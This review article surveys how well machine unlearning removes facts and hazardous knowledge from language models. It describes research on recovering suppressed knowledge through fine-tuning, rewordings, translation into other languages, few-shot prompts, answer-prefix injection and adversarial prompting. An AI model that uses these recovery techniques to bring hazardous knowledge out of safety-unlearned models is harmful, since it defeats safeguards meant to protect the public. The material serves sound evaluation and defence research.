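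It is also unclear why rewording only the questions should work. Yoon and colleagues argue that varied questions weaken the shared pattern, which forces training to suppress the names directly. But the answers still have equally repetitive openings, so the updates against those openings should still reinforce one another.

Alternatively, the base model may have given the names lower probabilities when the questions were worded in unfamiliar ways. Gradient ascent pushes harder on less probable tokens, so a name token with a probability of 0.7 would get thirty times the initial push of one with a probability of 0.99. If this explains the result, variety doesn't matter, and a single new wording for all ten authors should work as well as varied wordings. Testing both versions would distinguish the two explanations.

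The comparison of recovery covers only gradient ascent on TOFU. NPO and SCRUB would be the obvious methods to try next.

### Later work with varied wordings

Paraphrasing made less difference in *Unlearning That Lasts*, where the researchers unlearned a set of facts with and without it. Forgetting was broadly similar either way, although the effects on retained knowledge and general ability differed for some methods, particularly NPO and RMU. The comparison measured forgetting, not resistance to later fine-tuning, so it doesn't contradict Yoon and colleagues' main result. But it suggests that the faster forgetting they found may depend on how uniform TOFU's name questions are.

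*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses varied wording on a larger scale. Its SUITE data set has ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions of each forgotten question. Training on SUITE instead of a simpler set greatly improved several methods. With NPO, the share of facts about the Challenger disaster that the model still revealed fell from 96 to 12 per cent. But paraphrasing can't explain this improvement, because the simpler set had the same number of variants per question. SUITE also adds questions that give the fact and ask for the event, and a wider range of questions that the model should still answer.

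Some retained questions copy the form of a forgotten question. For example, one forgotten question asks how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart, and its counterpart asks how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres. Each of these retained questions is paired with the forgotten question it copies, so the model trains on answering one while it unlearns the other. The rest of the retain data is paired with forgotten questions in the same format. NPO left 12 per cent of the Challenger facts recoverable with pairing and 28 per cent without it.

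Peleg and colleagues then fine-tuned their unlearned models on the whole retain training set, the closest these experiments come to a matched test. They had unlearned 100 facts across four topics and counted a fact as remembered if any wording of a question brought it out. With JensUn++, their own refusal-based method, the number of remembered facts rose from 8 to 11 in a Llama model and from 10 to 12 in a Qwen model, but from 0 to 23 in a Ministral model. With GradDiff, which used the same varied training data, the number rose from 38 to 62 in the Llama model.

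Varied wording therefore doesn't reliably prevent recovery. The results can't show how much it helps, because every method in this test used it. They also can't isolate the effect of sentence form, because only about a sixth of the retain questions copy the form of forgotten ones, and more than half concern related topics.

### Checking the forget set before the audit

When the questions in a forget set are all alike, a model can pass an audit by no longer starting answers in one particular way. An auditor should measure how uniform the set is before trusting a pass. Any of Yoon and colleagues' three similarity measures would work, but the auditor should apply it to the questions and answers separately, because a developer may have reworded only the questions.

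The average similarity over all pairs of questions can hide the problem. Suppose a forget set has 200 questions about ten authors, with one question of each of 20 types per author. Only 900 of the 19,900 possible pairs are of the same type. If those pairs have a similarity of 0.6 and all other pairs 0.2, the average is only 0.22, and the set looks varied. A more informative measure is each question's highest similarity to any question about a different author, which in this example is always 0.6.

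No one has established a score above which a forget set is too uniform, and scores from different benchmarks may not be comparable. The measurement is more useful for choosing further tests. Where many questions are alike, the auditor can give the model the openings of their answers, which requires no training, and then fine-tune a copy of the model on questions of the same form about other people. If the developer reworded the forget set before unlearning, the fine-tuning questions should include both the old and new wordings.

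## Recovery without further training: rewording, other languages and inference

Most users can't fine-tune a deployed model, but any of them can reword a question, ask it in another language or ask about related facts. Lizzo and Heck call each way of reaching the same information an access path. TOFU's audit covers only one, the original question in English.

### Rewording the question

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), Doshi and Stickland ran an early test of other wordings. They removed biology and the hazardous knowledge in WMDP from two models, using RMU and LLMU (here, gradient ascent with a KL penalty). They then repeated the multiple-choice questions as poems, without jargon, in translation, or after five solved questions from an unrelated subject.

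Doshi and Stickland's most striking result is a 1,750 per cent rise in accuracy, from 1.0 to 17.8 per cent, when they translated the cybersecurity questions into Farsi for a Llama model. Both scores are below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because the model often gave no valid answer. Their figures imply that it answered about 2 per cent of the questions in English and 38 per cent in Farsi. In both languages, about half of its answers were right, which is as good as the base model. So the translation mainly got the model to answer more often, using knowledge it still had.

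Five solved chemistry questions similarly raised a Llama model's score on the biology test from 11.7 to 39.6 per cent (the base model scored 69.6). The evidence for RMU is weaker. Translation into Telugu raised one Zephyr model's biology score from 9.7 to 29.8 per cent, but the model then answered nearly every question and got only 31 per cent of them right. These scores are also the best from a long list of rewordings, which slightly inflates them.

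That Zephyr model still contained the knowledge. After fine-tuning on ordinary web text, it scored 59.9 per cent, compared with 64.6 per cent before unlearning. An auditor who tried only the rewordings could easily have concluded that RMU had removed most of the knowledge.

SUITE, the data set by Peleg and colleagues, tests rewording more systematically. It checks for under-forgetting, where the target information comes back when someone rewords the question or asks indirectly, and for over-forgetting, where the model loses knowledge outside the target. The two are hard to test together because the facts to forget are few, while the knowledge to keep includes everything else the model knows.

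SUITE has three kinds of question for each of 25 facts about the Challenger disaster, in which a space shuttle broke apart in 1986. One fact is that the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. A direct question names the Challenger and asks for the number of seconds. A reverse question gives the number and asks which shuttle it was. An indirect question asks how many seconds into the flight "the disaster of January 1986" occurred. Each question has 15 wordings, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them elicits it.

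Peleg and colleagues first applied unlearning to the disaster using a simpler training set of only direct questions. The table shows the percentage of facts that a Llama model still revealed, and its score on other facts about the same shuttle, such as the year of its first flight.

| Model | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Other facts about the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 92 | 92 | 100 | 44 |
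| GradDiff | 0 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 16 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

RMU would have passed an audit that used only direct questions, even though every fact was still recoverable in some other way. Unlike the indirect questions, though, the reverse questions are a slightly unfair test of individual facts. "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?" already includes the fact that a shuttle broke apart, so a model that had forgotten the number could still name the Challenger.

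RMU's results make sense if it responds mainly to the shuttle's name. Peleg and colleagues found that every capitalised "Challenger" triggered it, while lower-case "challenger" did not. The model failed at direct questions and at questions about the shuttle's first flight, which all contain the name. It answered most of the reverse and indirect questions, which leave the name out. A single fault can therefore cause both under-forgetting and over-forgetting.

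Models unlearned with other methods also had trouble with the name "Challenger". When asked which letter is the first to appear a second time in the word, the base model correctly answered L, but every unlearned model except the one trained with JensUn++ gave a wrong or meaningless answer.

JensUn++ trains the model to refuse questions about the forgotten facts and to keep its original output distribution on everything else. Both parts of the loss use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The forgetting part reaches its minimum when the model always refuses, so it stops pushing the model to change at that point, whereas gradient ascent continues to.

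Template injection showed that the model gives the fact once somebody supplies the start of the answer, and the method also trains against this weakness. In half of the training examples, the refusal comes straight after the question. In the other half, it comes after the first $i$ tokens of the true answer, with $i$ chosen with probability proportional to $1/i$. The model learns to break off and refuse even when it has begun the right answer.

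When Peleg and colleagues used JensUn++ and SUITE's full training data to remove four topics one after another from the Llama model, the share of facts it revealed fell from 95 to 3 per cent. Its score on retained questions fell only from 53.2 to 51.6. The older JensUn method left 14 per cent of the facts, and 77 per cent of its replies to forgotten questions were gibberish, compared with none for JensUn++. Questions in French and Spanish, role-play and other tricks raised the share of facts revealed by at most two percentage points with any of the methods. This is the best result against rewording in these studies, though fine-tuning can still bring facts back, as it did in the Ministral model.

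In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) found much more leakage with adversarial prompts. They tested NPO, RMU and two related methods on the two authors in TOFU's 1 per cent split. All four models passed the KS test, with forget quality between 0.765 and 0.999. Under adversarial prompting, 72.8 to 84.3 per cent of their replies counted as leaks, close to the base model's 87.5 per cent.

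The true rate may be well below that. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a leak. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and agreed with the judge on seven. The judge gave 0.739 to a reply that said an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, although the stored answer was a florist and a game developer. Its scores also correlated strongly (0.924) with ROUGE-L, which rewards stock phrasing. A retrained model would have learned that phrasing from the other authors, so it might also be counted as leaking quite often, but the comparison includes only the base model.

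Some of the leaks are certainly real. One unlearned model reproduced the stored sentence about an invented author winning the Prix Goncourt, and a model that had never seen that sentence could hardly have guessed it.

### Asking in another language

Translating a question changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning, so it is a natural way to test whether forgetting depends on wording. Lizzo and Heck introduced cTOFU, a multilingual version of TOFU, in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). It has the same questions in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, with Hindi and Chinese also written in the Latin alphabet. The researchers unlearn TOFU's fictional authors in one language and audit the model in another.

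Bad translations could be mistaken for failures to forget, so fluent bilingual reviewers checked 400 examples per language. The share they accepted ranged from 93.25 per cent for romanised Chinese to 99.25 per cent for Italian. Scores on COMET-Kiwi, an automatic measure of translation quality, were above 0.85 for every language scored.

In their October 2026 position paper, Lizzo and Heck focus on Llama 3 and their own method, UNLEARN. The table shows forget quality on the 10 per cent split, where they require a value above 0.1.

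| Audit language | Before unlearning | Unlearned in English | Unlearned in Hindi script |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | $2 \times 10^{-15}$ | 0.257 | 0.002 |
| Spanish | $4 \times 10^{-13}$ | 0.197 | $4 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Italian | $9 \times 10^{-17}$ | 0.249 | $9 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Romanised Hindi | $8 \times 10^{-12}$ | 0.174 | 0.090 |
| Hindi script | $8 \times 10^{-17}$ | 0.040 | 0.154 |

The model unlearned in English passes every test except those in Hindi script. Lizzo and Heck take this as evidence that a model can meet a fixed criterion while the information "remains accessible through another access path".

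The Hindi result alone is weak evidence for that. P-values exaggerate the difference between the languages, and the gap $D$ between the unlearned and retrained models is a better measure of it. With 400 questions, a p-value of 0.040 corresponds to a gap of about 0.10, and 0.174 to about 0.08. Before unlearning, the gap in Hindi script was about 0.31. Unlearning in English therefore closed most of the gap in Hindi too, and the model narrowly missed the pass mark.

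A failed KS test also doesn't show that any answer came back, because a damaged model can fail it too. Damage is a serious possibility, since utility in Hindi script fell from 0.41 to 0.28 when the researchers unlearned in English. Translation errors are a less likely explanation, because the reviewers rejected more of the translations in romanised Hindi than in Hindi script, yet the model passed the test in romanised Hindi.

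Unlearning in Hindi gave much stronger evidence. The model then passed in Hindi script but failed in English, Spanish and Italian, with gaps of 0.13 to 0.19. Utility in English fell by less than a third, from 0.62 to 0.43. A developer who unlearned and audited only in Hindi would have missed the large gaps in the other languages. Aya 23, a model built to be multilingual, showed the same pattern in both directions.

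Results for Chinese are harder to interpret. Mixtral failed badly in Chinese after unlearning in English, but its utility in Chinese was only 0.05 to begin with, so it could barely answer any questions.

Lizzo and Heck explain the pattern by how the model stores facts. UNLEARN trains a low-rank matrix $T$ for each layer that captures the material to be forgotten. It then computes $T'$, a version of $T$ without the directions that related tasks also use, and subtracts a mixture of the two from the layer's weights:

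$$W' = W - \alpha T' - (1-\alpha)T.$$

The matrices for different languages overlapped substantially. When the researchers subtracted only the shared part, the model forgot in all the languages, whereas subtracting only the remainder for one language made it forget mainly in that language. Because these experiments changed the weights, they are better evidence than the overlap alone for a shared store of facts with smaller language-specific additions. They don't explain the asymmetry, because if Hindi and English use the same shared part, unlearning in Hindi should have removed more of the English knowledge than it did.

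Gupta and colleagues got almost the opposite result with plain translated questions. They put 40 forgotten questions into seven languages, and only 2.95 per cent of the replies counted as leaks. The rate was 10 per cent in German and zero in Hindi, Arabic and Japanese.

cTOFU compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers, while Gupta and colleagues counted a reply as a leak if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3. If the stored answer was in English, even a correct reply in Hindi would share almost no words with it. The base model's score on the same questions would show whether this happened, but the results by language cover only the unlearned models. The zero for Hindi is therefore weak evidence that the facts are inaccessible in Hindi.

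The size of the forget set also matters. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) uses TOFU's 1 per cent split because real requests often concern only a few people. But that split has only 40 questions, so few that the KS test would miss even the failures in Lizzo and Heck's Hindi experiment.

Lizzo and Heck propose that benchmarks test at three levels. In-distribution forgetting uses the original questions, as most audits do now. Access-path generalisation changes the form of the questions but keeps their meaning, using paraphrases, translations, other scripts, or images in place of text, for example. Adversarial recoverability covers deliberate attempts to extract the information, including by further training. Each benchmark should state which paths it tested, and the choice should depend on the privacy claim the developer wants to make.

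The scheme would make results easier to compare, and it would stop developers from presenting a pass on English questions as proof of deletion. But benign relearning fits the scheme badly. It counts as a third-level attack, although a customer can cause it by accident with ordinary training data. A developer who took the levels as an order of priority might leave the test for it until last, even though that test matters for every model open to fine-tuning.

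### When a forgotten question spoils a harmless one

Some real questions are hard to sort into what a model should forget and what it should keep. Hu, Kale and colleagues give the example of someone asking whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. Botox is made from botulinum toxin, which is also a potential biological weapon, so a model that has unlearned information about bioweapons might fail to answer this reasonable medical question.

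Their BLUR benchmark, which also supplies the graded relearning texts, tests a simpler kind of mixture, joining a question about material the model was meant to forget to a harmless one. One prompt asks what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised and then asks for the name of Iorek Byrnison's kingdom, from a different series of novels. A retrained model would easily answer the second question.

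The score compares the model's reply with the base model's answer when asked only the harmless question. After gradient ascent on Harry Potter, the score was 0.311 when the researchers asked the harmless question alone and 0.142 when they also asked about the forgotten material. After NPO on RWKU, the scores were 0.191 and 0.053. Hu, Kale and colleagues conclude that including the question about forgotten material worsens the answer to the harmless one.

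Some of this drop probably comes from the format. The base model might also score lower on the joint question, because it has to answer two things and may word the second answer differently. In one published example, the base model gave a statement about a prime number $p$ when asked only about Euler's theorem, but began a different statement about products of primes when the same prompt also asked about cloning a virus. The size of this effect is unknown without the base model's score on the joint questions.

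The perplexity results include a comparison with the base model. On Harry Potter, the base model's perplexity hardly changed when the researchers added the forgotten question (1.53 to 1.54), but the SCRUB model's rose from 2.2 to 6.3. On RWKU, the perplexity of the gradient ascent model fell from 3.6 to 2.6. So by this measure, the interference occurs in only some models.

A second BLUR test replaces wrong options in MMLU questions with words from the forgotten material. In one algebra question, an incorrect number becomes "Mpro", the name of a viral enzyme. If anything, this should make the question easier. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB scored about the same as before, but RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0 to 49.7 per cent. Peleg and colleagues' finding about the word "Challenger" also suggests that an unlearned model can break down at certain words, whatever the question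 is about.

Over-forgetting of this kind is easy to miss because a standard audit tests forgotten and retained material separately. Over-forgetting also limits how far a developer can go in blocking new ways of reaching the forgotten material, since unlearning that reacts to every mention of a topic will block more rewordings but also ruin more harmless answers.

### Deducing a deleted fact

Sometimes a model has completely lost a fact but still knows other facts that imply it. Suppose a model knows five facts about an invented family, and Ana asks the developer to delete the first.

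| Label | Fact |
|---|---|
| Target | Ana is Cora's mother |
| A | Ben is Cora's father |
| B | Ana is Ben's wife |
| C | Cora and Dan are full siblings |
| D | Ana is Dan's mother |

In graph form, the people are points and the facts are labelled lines between them. Deleting the line from Ana to Cora leaves two other routes between them. One goes through Ben, if a father's wife is the child's mother (A and B). The other goes through Dan, because full siblings have the same mother (C and D). To block both routes, the developer also has to delete at least one fact from each pair, making at least three deletions in total.

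*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) defines this goal formally. Let $K$ be the set of facts the model knew, $U$ the facts it has lost and $R$ a set of rules. Unlearning a fact $k$ is deep if the remaining facts, $K \setminus U$, do not imply $k under $R$, and superficial if the model has lost $k$ but the remaining facts still imply it. A developer also wants to keep as much as possible, so the aim is a minimal deep unlearning. The family example has four minimal solutions, one for each way of choosing one fact from each pair. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes the practical problem as working backwards from the target to find which supporting facts to remove.

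Fixed rules make inference look more certain than it usually is. Ben's wife could be Cora's stepmother. A model may also be unsure whether Ben is Cora's father.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, therefore attach a confidence to every fact. They ask the model whether a statement is true, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as the options, and compute the entropy of its answer:

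$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

To build the graph, the researchers start from the subject of the deleted fact and follow connections of up to three steps, using a public database of facts to decide what to ask. A fact enters the graph if the model answers "Yes" with an entropy of at most 1. For example, a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the other two answers 0.05 each has an entropy of 0.57 bits. The researchers then give only the graph to a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which rates from 0 to 5 how confidently it can infer the deleted fact.

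Their effectiveness score is the average relative fall in this rating. A fact whose rating drops from 5 to 2 scores 0.6. They compare this with the score from a standard check, which measures only the model's confidence in the target itself.

Wei and colleagues tested five unlearning methods on two models, with 200 target facts for each. In most of the 40 settings, effectiveness was at least 20 per cent lower when the judge could use the related facts, and in more than half it was over 30 per cent lower. They conclude that standard audits overestimate forgetting.

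The percentages exaggerate the practical difference, because many of them compare two very small numbers. In one setting effectiveness fell by 74 per cent, from 0.027 to 0.007, but the standard check had already shown that the model had forgotten almost nothing. Only two of the 40 settings scored at least 0.5 on the standard check and also left at least 80 per cent of the model's answers about neighbouring facts unchanged. In those two, counting the related facts lowered effectiveness by 15 per cent (from 0.690 to 0.585) and 24 per cent (from 0.702 to 0.534). These overestimates are still worth correcting, but they are much smaller than the headline figures.

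Some of the inferences are also closer to guesses. In one example, the model became uncertain whether B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, an office complex in Toronto. It still linked the architects to a property company and identified that company as the owner of the complex. The judge inferred the deleted fact from these two links, but an architect that has worked for a company may not have designed all its buildings. Three doctoral students rated a sample of 50 graphs and mostly agreed with the judge, so its ratings seem to be reasonable estimates of what a person would infer, though this agreement doesn't show that the inferences are correct.

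Unlearning is usually defined by comparison with a model retrained without the target information, so it often doesn't require a developer to delete other facts from which the target could be deduced. A model retrained without the statement that Mount Fuji is a volcano would still contain the facts that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, and could deduce from them that it is a volcano. If an unlearned model can make the same deduction, that doesn't count as a failure of unlearning under this definition. Wei and colleagues' test has no retrained model for comparison, so it can't distinguish information that survived unlearning from information that can be deduced afresh from other facts.

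The purpose of the deletion may require a stricter standard. Copyright does not, because it covers only wording. But a patient who wants a diagnosis removed gains little if the model can still name the clinic and the drug, since these can reveal the diagnosis. With hazardous knowledge, the developer wants to remove the model's ability to work out a dangerous procedure, regardless of where the information came from.

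Meeting the stricter standard can require deleting facts that other people want the model to keep. To hide that Ana is Cora's mother, the developer may have to delete who Cora's father is, and Ben may have wanted the model to know that. Wei and colleagues found that when unlearned models kept most of their knowledge about nearby facts, they generally kept most of the supporting facts too. The largest reductions in what the judge could infer often came with heavy losses of surrounding knowledge.

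### When the request doesn't match what the model knows

A person who wants related facts deleted has to list them, but usually can't see which ones the model learned. The list may therefore leave out facts the model learned or include facts it never did. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this mismatch forget-set misalignment in *Confess What You Know*.

They created both problems on purpose with 20 TOFU authors. The model learned ten facts about each author, but the unlearning request covered only five. In a second version, the request also included five facts that the model had never seen. The table gives the average probability of the stored answers after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

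| Facts | Before | Request for known facts | Unknown facts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known but left out | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Other invented authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |
| Real authors | 0.058 | 0.063 | 0.004 |

Unlearning five facts about an author reduced recall of the other five, which the request left out, only about as much as it reduced recall of facts about entirely different authors. An audit based on the same request would also miss the other five, since its questions come from the forget set.

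Adding unknown facts hardly improved forgetting but lowered the probabilities for everybody else. Kim and colleagues explain this with the dot product of gradients, the same first-order approximation that Yoon and colleagues use to explain relearning. The gradient for unknown facts overlapped much more with the gradient for retained facts than the gradient for known facts did. Because there was nothing specific to erase, the update mostly damaged what all the answers have in common.

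The damage is much smaller in the model's actual replies. When the unknown facts were included, the ROUGE-L score fell from 0.640 to 0.609 for other invented authors and from 0.776 to 0.750 for real authors. The experiment also used gradient ascent with no retain term, the method most likely to harm other knowledge. It shows that requests to unlearn unknown facts can do harm, but a developer using a better method might see very little.

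Kim and colleagues propose building the forget set from the model's own answers. Their procedure, CONFS, prompts the model for information about a named person. GPT-4o splits the reply into single facts, and follow-up questions draw out details, such as the year a book appeared. CONFS then drops facts that the model doesn't repeat consistently and turns the rest into questions for unlearning. With gradient ascent on TOFU, this lowered ROUGE-L on the forgotten authors to 0.374 and left it at 0.847 on the retained ones. Unlearning with TOFU's own forget questions gave 0.542 and 0.566.

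CONFS would help most when nobody has the original training data, as is usual when a person finds private details in a chatbot's answers. But it can collect only what the model outputs when prompted. A fact that the model outputs only in Spanish, or only in answer to an indirect question, could be missing from the forget set and from any audit built from it.

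## Relearning tests designed to separate hidden from removed knowledge

When an unlearned answer comes back after fine-tuning, it may have remained in the weights, or the fine-tuning may have taught the model the answer or something from which it could guess the answer. Checking the relearning set for leaks catches only obvious cases. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to address this problem, starting with a definition of removal.

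### A definition of removal

Suppose a model has to say whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. Now imagine a world in which it was 1949 and the model's training data reflected that. If unlearning really removes the fact, the final weights should be the same in both worlds, apart from the random variation between training runs. With $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the weights after training and $U$ for the unlearning method, the requirement is

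$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0.$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If it is zero, no method that uses the weights can do better than guessing.

The definition covers only facts that people can't guess from general knowledge. It also doesn't require the model to keep working, since erasing every weight would satisfy it.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, because that would take many training runs with different answers. A successful attack does set a lower bound, though. If an attacker with no other source of information answers a two-option question correctly with probability $a$, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, Fano's inequality gives

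$$I(U(\theta); Y) \ge 1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a).$$

An accuracy of 90 per cent means that the weights contain at least 0.53 of the one bit needed to answer the question. A failed attack sets no upper bound on how much the weights contain, because a better attack might succeed.

### Retraining on part of the forget set

Deeb and Roger start with facts that are independent of one another, so knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the others. They split the facts at random into two sets, $T$ and $V$, and unlearn both. They then fine-tune the unlearned model on $T$ and test it only on $V$. Since the facts in $T$ reveal nothing about those in $V$, a model that answers questions about $V$ much better than chance must have kept that information.

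Their main model was Llama 3 8B. Each of the four data sets had 785 facts split into five equal parts, four for retraining (628 facts) and one for the test (157). Years contained 20th-century events and their dates. The second set was a version of WMDP without near-duplicates, and the third came from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. The fourth, Random Birthdays, paired invented names with random birth years. The researchers first had to teach the model these pairs by fine-tuning.

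They tested GradDiff, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. Their main measure is the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the base model after retraining on } T}.$$

The base model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format might raise its score too.

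For the three data sets of facts from ordinary training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method, in models that had lost no more than 5 per cent of their accuracy on retained material. Even when the researchers strengthened RMU on Years until retained accuracy had dropped to 25 per cent, retraining restored most of the forgotten dates.

The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because it counts lucky guesses. If the base model scored 60 per cent after retraining, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean the unlearned model scored 53 per cent. Guessing alone would score 25 per cent, so the unlearned model would have regained 79 per cent of the base model's advantage over chance.

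Recovery didn't require the relearning set to match the form of the forget set, since the researchers unlearned the facts as plain sentences and retrained on multiple-choice questions. However, the test was also multiple-choice, so the relearning set did match its form. On MMLU, the facts in $T$ and $V$ came from different groups of subjects, so they had little in common except the multiple-choice layout and having been suppressed by the same unlearning run.

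*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) proposes that retraining on some forgotten facts restores the rest because unlearning inhibits all of them through a single mechanism, which the retraining removes. Shared phrasing might then be one way to disable that mechanism, but not the only one.

On Random Birthdays, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rates for GradDiff and training on wrong answers fell below 35 per cent. That is close to no recovery, because a model that had never learned the birthdays scored up to 31.2 per cent after the same retraining. If the base model scored nearly 100 per cent, a recovery rate of 35 per cent would be an accuracy of about 35 per cent.

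To check whether the test could miss hidden birthdays, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew still contained them. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, to an accuracy of 98 per cent. They then froze those layers and applied GradDiff to the second half, which lowered accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 35 per cent. Retraining on $T$ quickly raised it to 83 per cent. The test can therefore detect hidden birthdays, at least when the unlearning method can't change the layers that store them.

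The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial, easily reversed changes. If so, TOFU and similar benchmarks may make unlearning look more robust than it would be for ordinary knowledge. But one data set is weak evidence for this, and the names in Yoon and colleagues' TOFU experiment came back easily.

The birthday result also changed between versions of the paper. An earlier data set accidentally gave a few people the same name but different birthdays, and retraining recovered the information. After a reviewer's question led the researchers to remove the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for GradDiff and training on wrong answers. The corrected birthday result is an exception to the claim in a forum post about the work, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, that no technique came close to halving held-out accuracy on any data set.

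### Giving a retrained model the same training

Independent facts are hard to find, and a few flawed examples can evidently change the result. A second control is to fine-tune a retrained model in exactly the same way. Yoon and colleagues used this control on TOFU to show that their relearning sets had not taught the missing names.

Siddiqui and colleagues build a definition on this comparison. Let $M_U$ be the unlearned model, $M_R$ the retrained model, $A'$ the fine-tuning procedure and $S$ the relearning set. An unlearning method is tamper resistant if

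$$\text{acc}_F(A'(M_U, S)) \le \text{acc}_F(A'(M_R, S)),$$

where $\text{acc}_F$ is accuracy on forgotten examples that are not in $S$. The relearning set may contain some of the forget set, because the retrained model learns from those examples too.

Their experiments with image classifiers show why the choice of targets matters. When the forget set contained typical pictures of aeroplanes, a model retrained without them still recognized nearly all of them, so the test could not distinguish good unlearning from bad. The researchers switched to 500 atypical pictures, on which the retrained model scored just under 50 per cent. Its score stayed there after fine-tuning on the retained data, while the same fine-tuning led several unlearned models to recognize almost all the forgotten pictures again.

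Without retrained models as a control, teaching can easily look like recovery. *Source-Free Class Relearning* reports two attacks on image classifiers that had forgotten a whole class, with results for ten classes. One attack trains on the original data. Averaged over the ten classes, it raised accuracy on the forgotten class from almost zero to 58 per cent in models unlearned with a form of gradient ascent. But it raised the retrained models from zero to 72 per cent, so the 58 per cent is no evidence that any knowledge of the class had survived. The other attack uses no original data. It reached 59 per cent in the unlearned models and 29 per cent in the retrained ones, an advantage of about 30 points for the unlearned models.

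A relearning set that contains the answers can still be informative if the retrained model learns little from it. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned TOFU models for one pass on either the forget set alone or the forget and retain sets together. The table shows how much extraction strength rose in their one-billion-parameter models, averaged over forget sets of three sizes.

| Model | Forget set | Both sets |
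|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.067 | 0.315 |
| GradDiff | 0.142 | 0.318 |
| NPO | 0.071 | 0.205 |
| RMU | 0.315 | 0.637 |

The retrained model learned almost nothing from one pass over the answers, so most of the other models' improvement came from knowledge they already had.

Fazel and colleagues subtract the two models' gains instead of comparing their final scores. Writing $m$ for a model's score on the forgotten facts and a prime for the model after fine-tuning, their measure of leakage is

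$$[m(M_U') - m(M_U)] - [m(M_R') - m(M_R)].$$

They need the second bracket because facts in a knowledge graph predict one another, so even the retrained model partly regains the missing ones.

Leakage and tamper resistance can disagree. Suppose unlearning overshoots and leaves accuracy at zero, while a model retrained without the data scores 50 per cent. If fine-tuning raises the unlearned model to 50 per cent and leaves the retrained model unchanged, leakage is 50 points. Yet the unlearned model is tamper resistant by Siddiqui and colleagues' inequality, because it has recovered only to the retrained model's level. An auditor should report both measures.

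The score before fine-tuning also matters. Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model, which barely changed its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions (56.2 per cent, against 58.3 before). Fine-tuning on retained data then lowered accuracy by another 2.7 points. That change alone would make the model look very robust, although it had hardly forgotten anything.

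A single retrained model is also an imperfect reference. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) trained models on the same four data sets in four different orders, then unlearned one of the sets in the same way, and the outcomes differed. The paper also proves that predictions can diverge exponentially with the number of unlearning steps in a simplified linear model. Training order may therefore explain some of the difference between an unlearned and a retrained model, so a fair comparison needs several unlearned models and several retrained ones.

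### Slow recovery and recovery in one step

Methods from 2026 do much better on Deeb and Roger's test. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B, retraining on 80 per cent of the forget set and testing on the rest. The table gives accuracies in per cent for RMU and for their best combination of methods, which includes their own Minor Component Unlearning (MCU).

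| Forget set and method | Base model | Unlearned | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity, RMU | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| WMDP cybersecurity, with MCU | 57.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| WMDP biology, RMU | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| WMDP biology, with MCU | 64.0 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Years, RMU | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 |
| Years, with MCU | 68.4 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

Models unlearned with MCU also kept nearly all their general knowledge, scoring 63.8 to 64.7 on MMLU, against 65.1 for the base model. The earlier finding that retraining restores nearly all the unlearned knowledge therefore no longer holds for every method.

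It is less clear that MCU removes the facts. Xiao and colleagues break a model's activations into directions and rank them by how much the activations vary along each. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the few directions with the most variation, and retraining often reverses more than 90 per cent of that change. MCU puts the change into the other directions. In a linear approximation, the share of the change that $t$ retraining steps reverse along direction $k$ is

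$$1 - e^{-c\sigma_k^2 t},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance and $c$ a constant. If ten steps reverse 90 per cent of the change along one direction, they reverse only about 2 per cent along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. But 1,000 steps would reverse 90 per cent there too.

Taken alone, this formula implies that MCU would only delay recovery. Xiao and colleagues argue that even unlimited retraining would not restore the low-variance directions, because the updates from different examples cancel out along them. Much longer retraining runs would test that argument directly.

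A test with a fixed training budget also leaves open whether a model that recovers slowly could catch up with more training. Ataee and Triantafillou fine-tune every model for five passes over 50 forgotten documents, and they claim only to rank the models at that budget.

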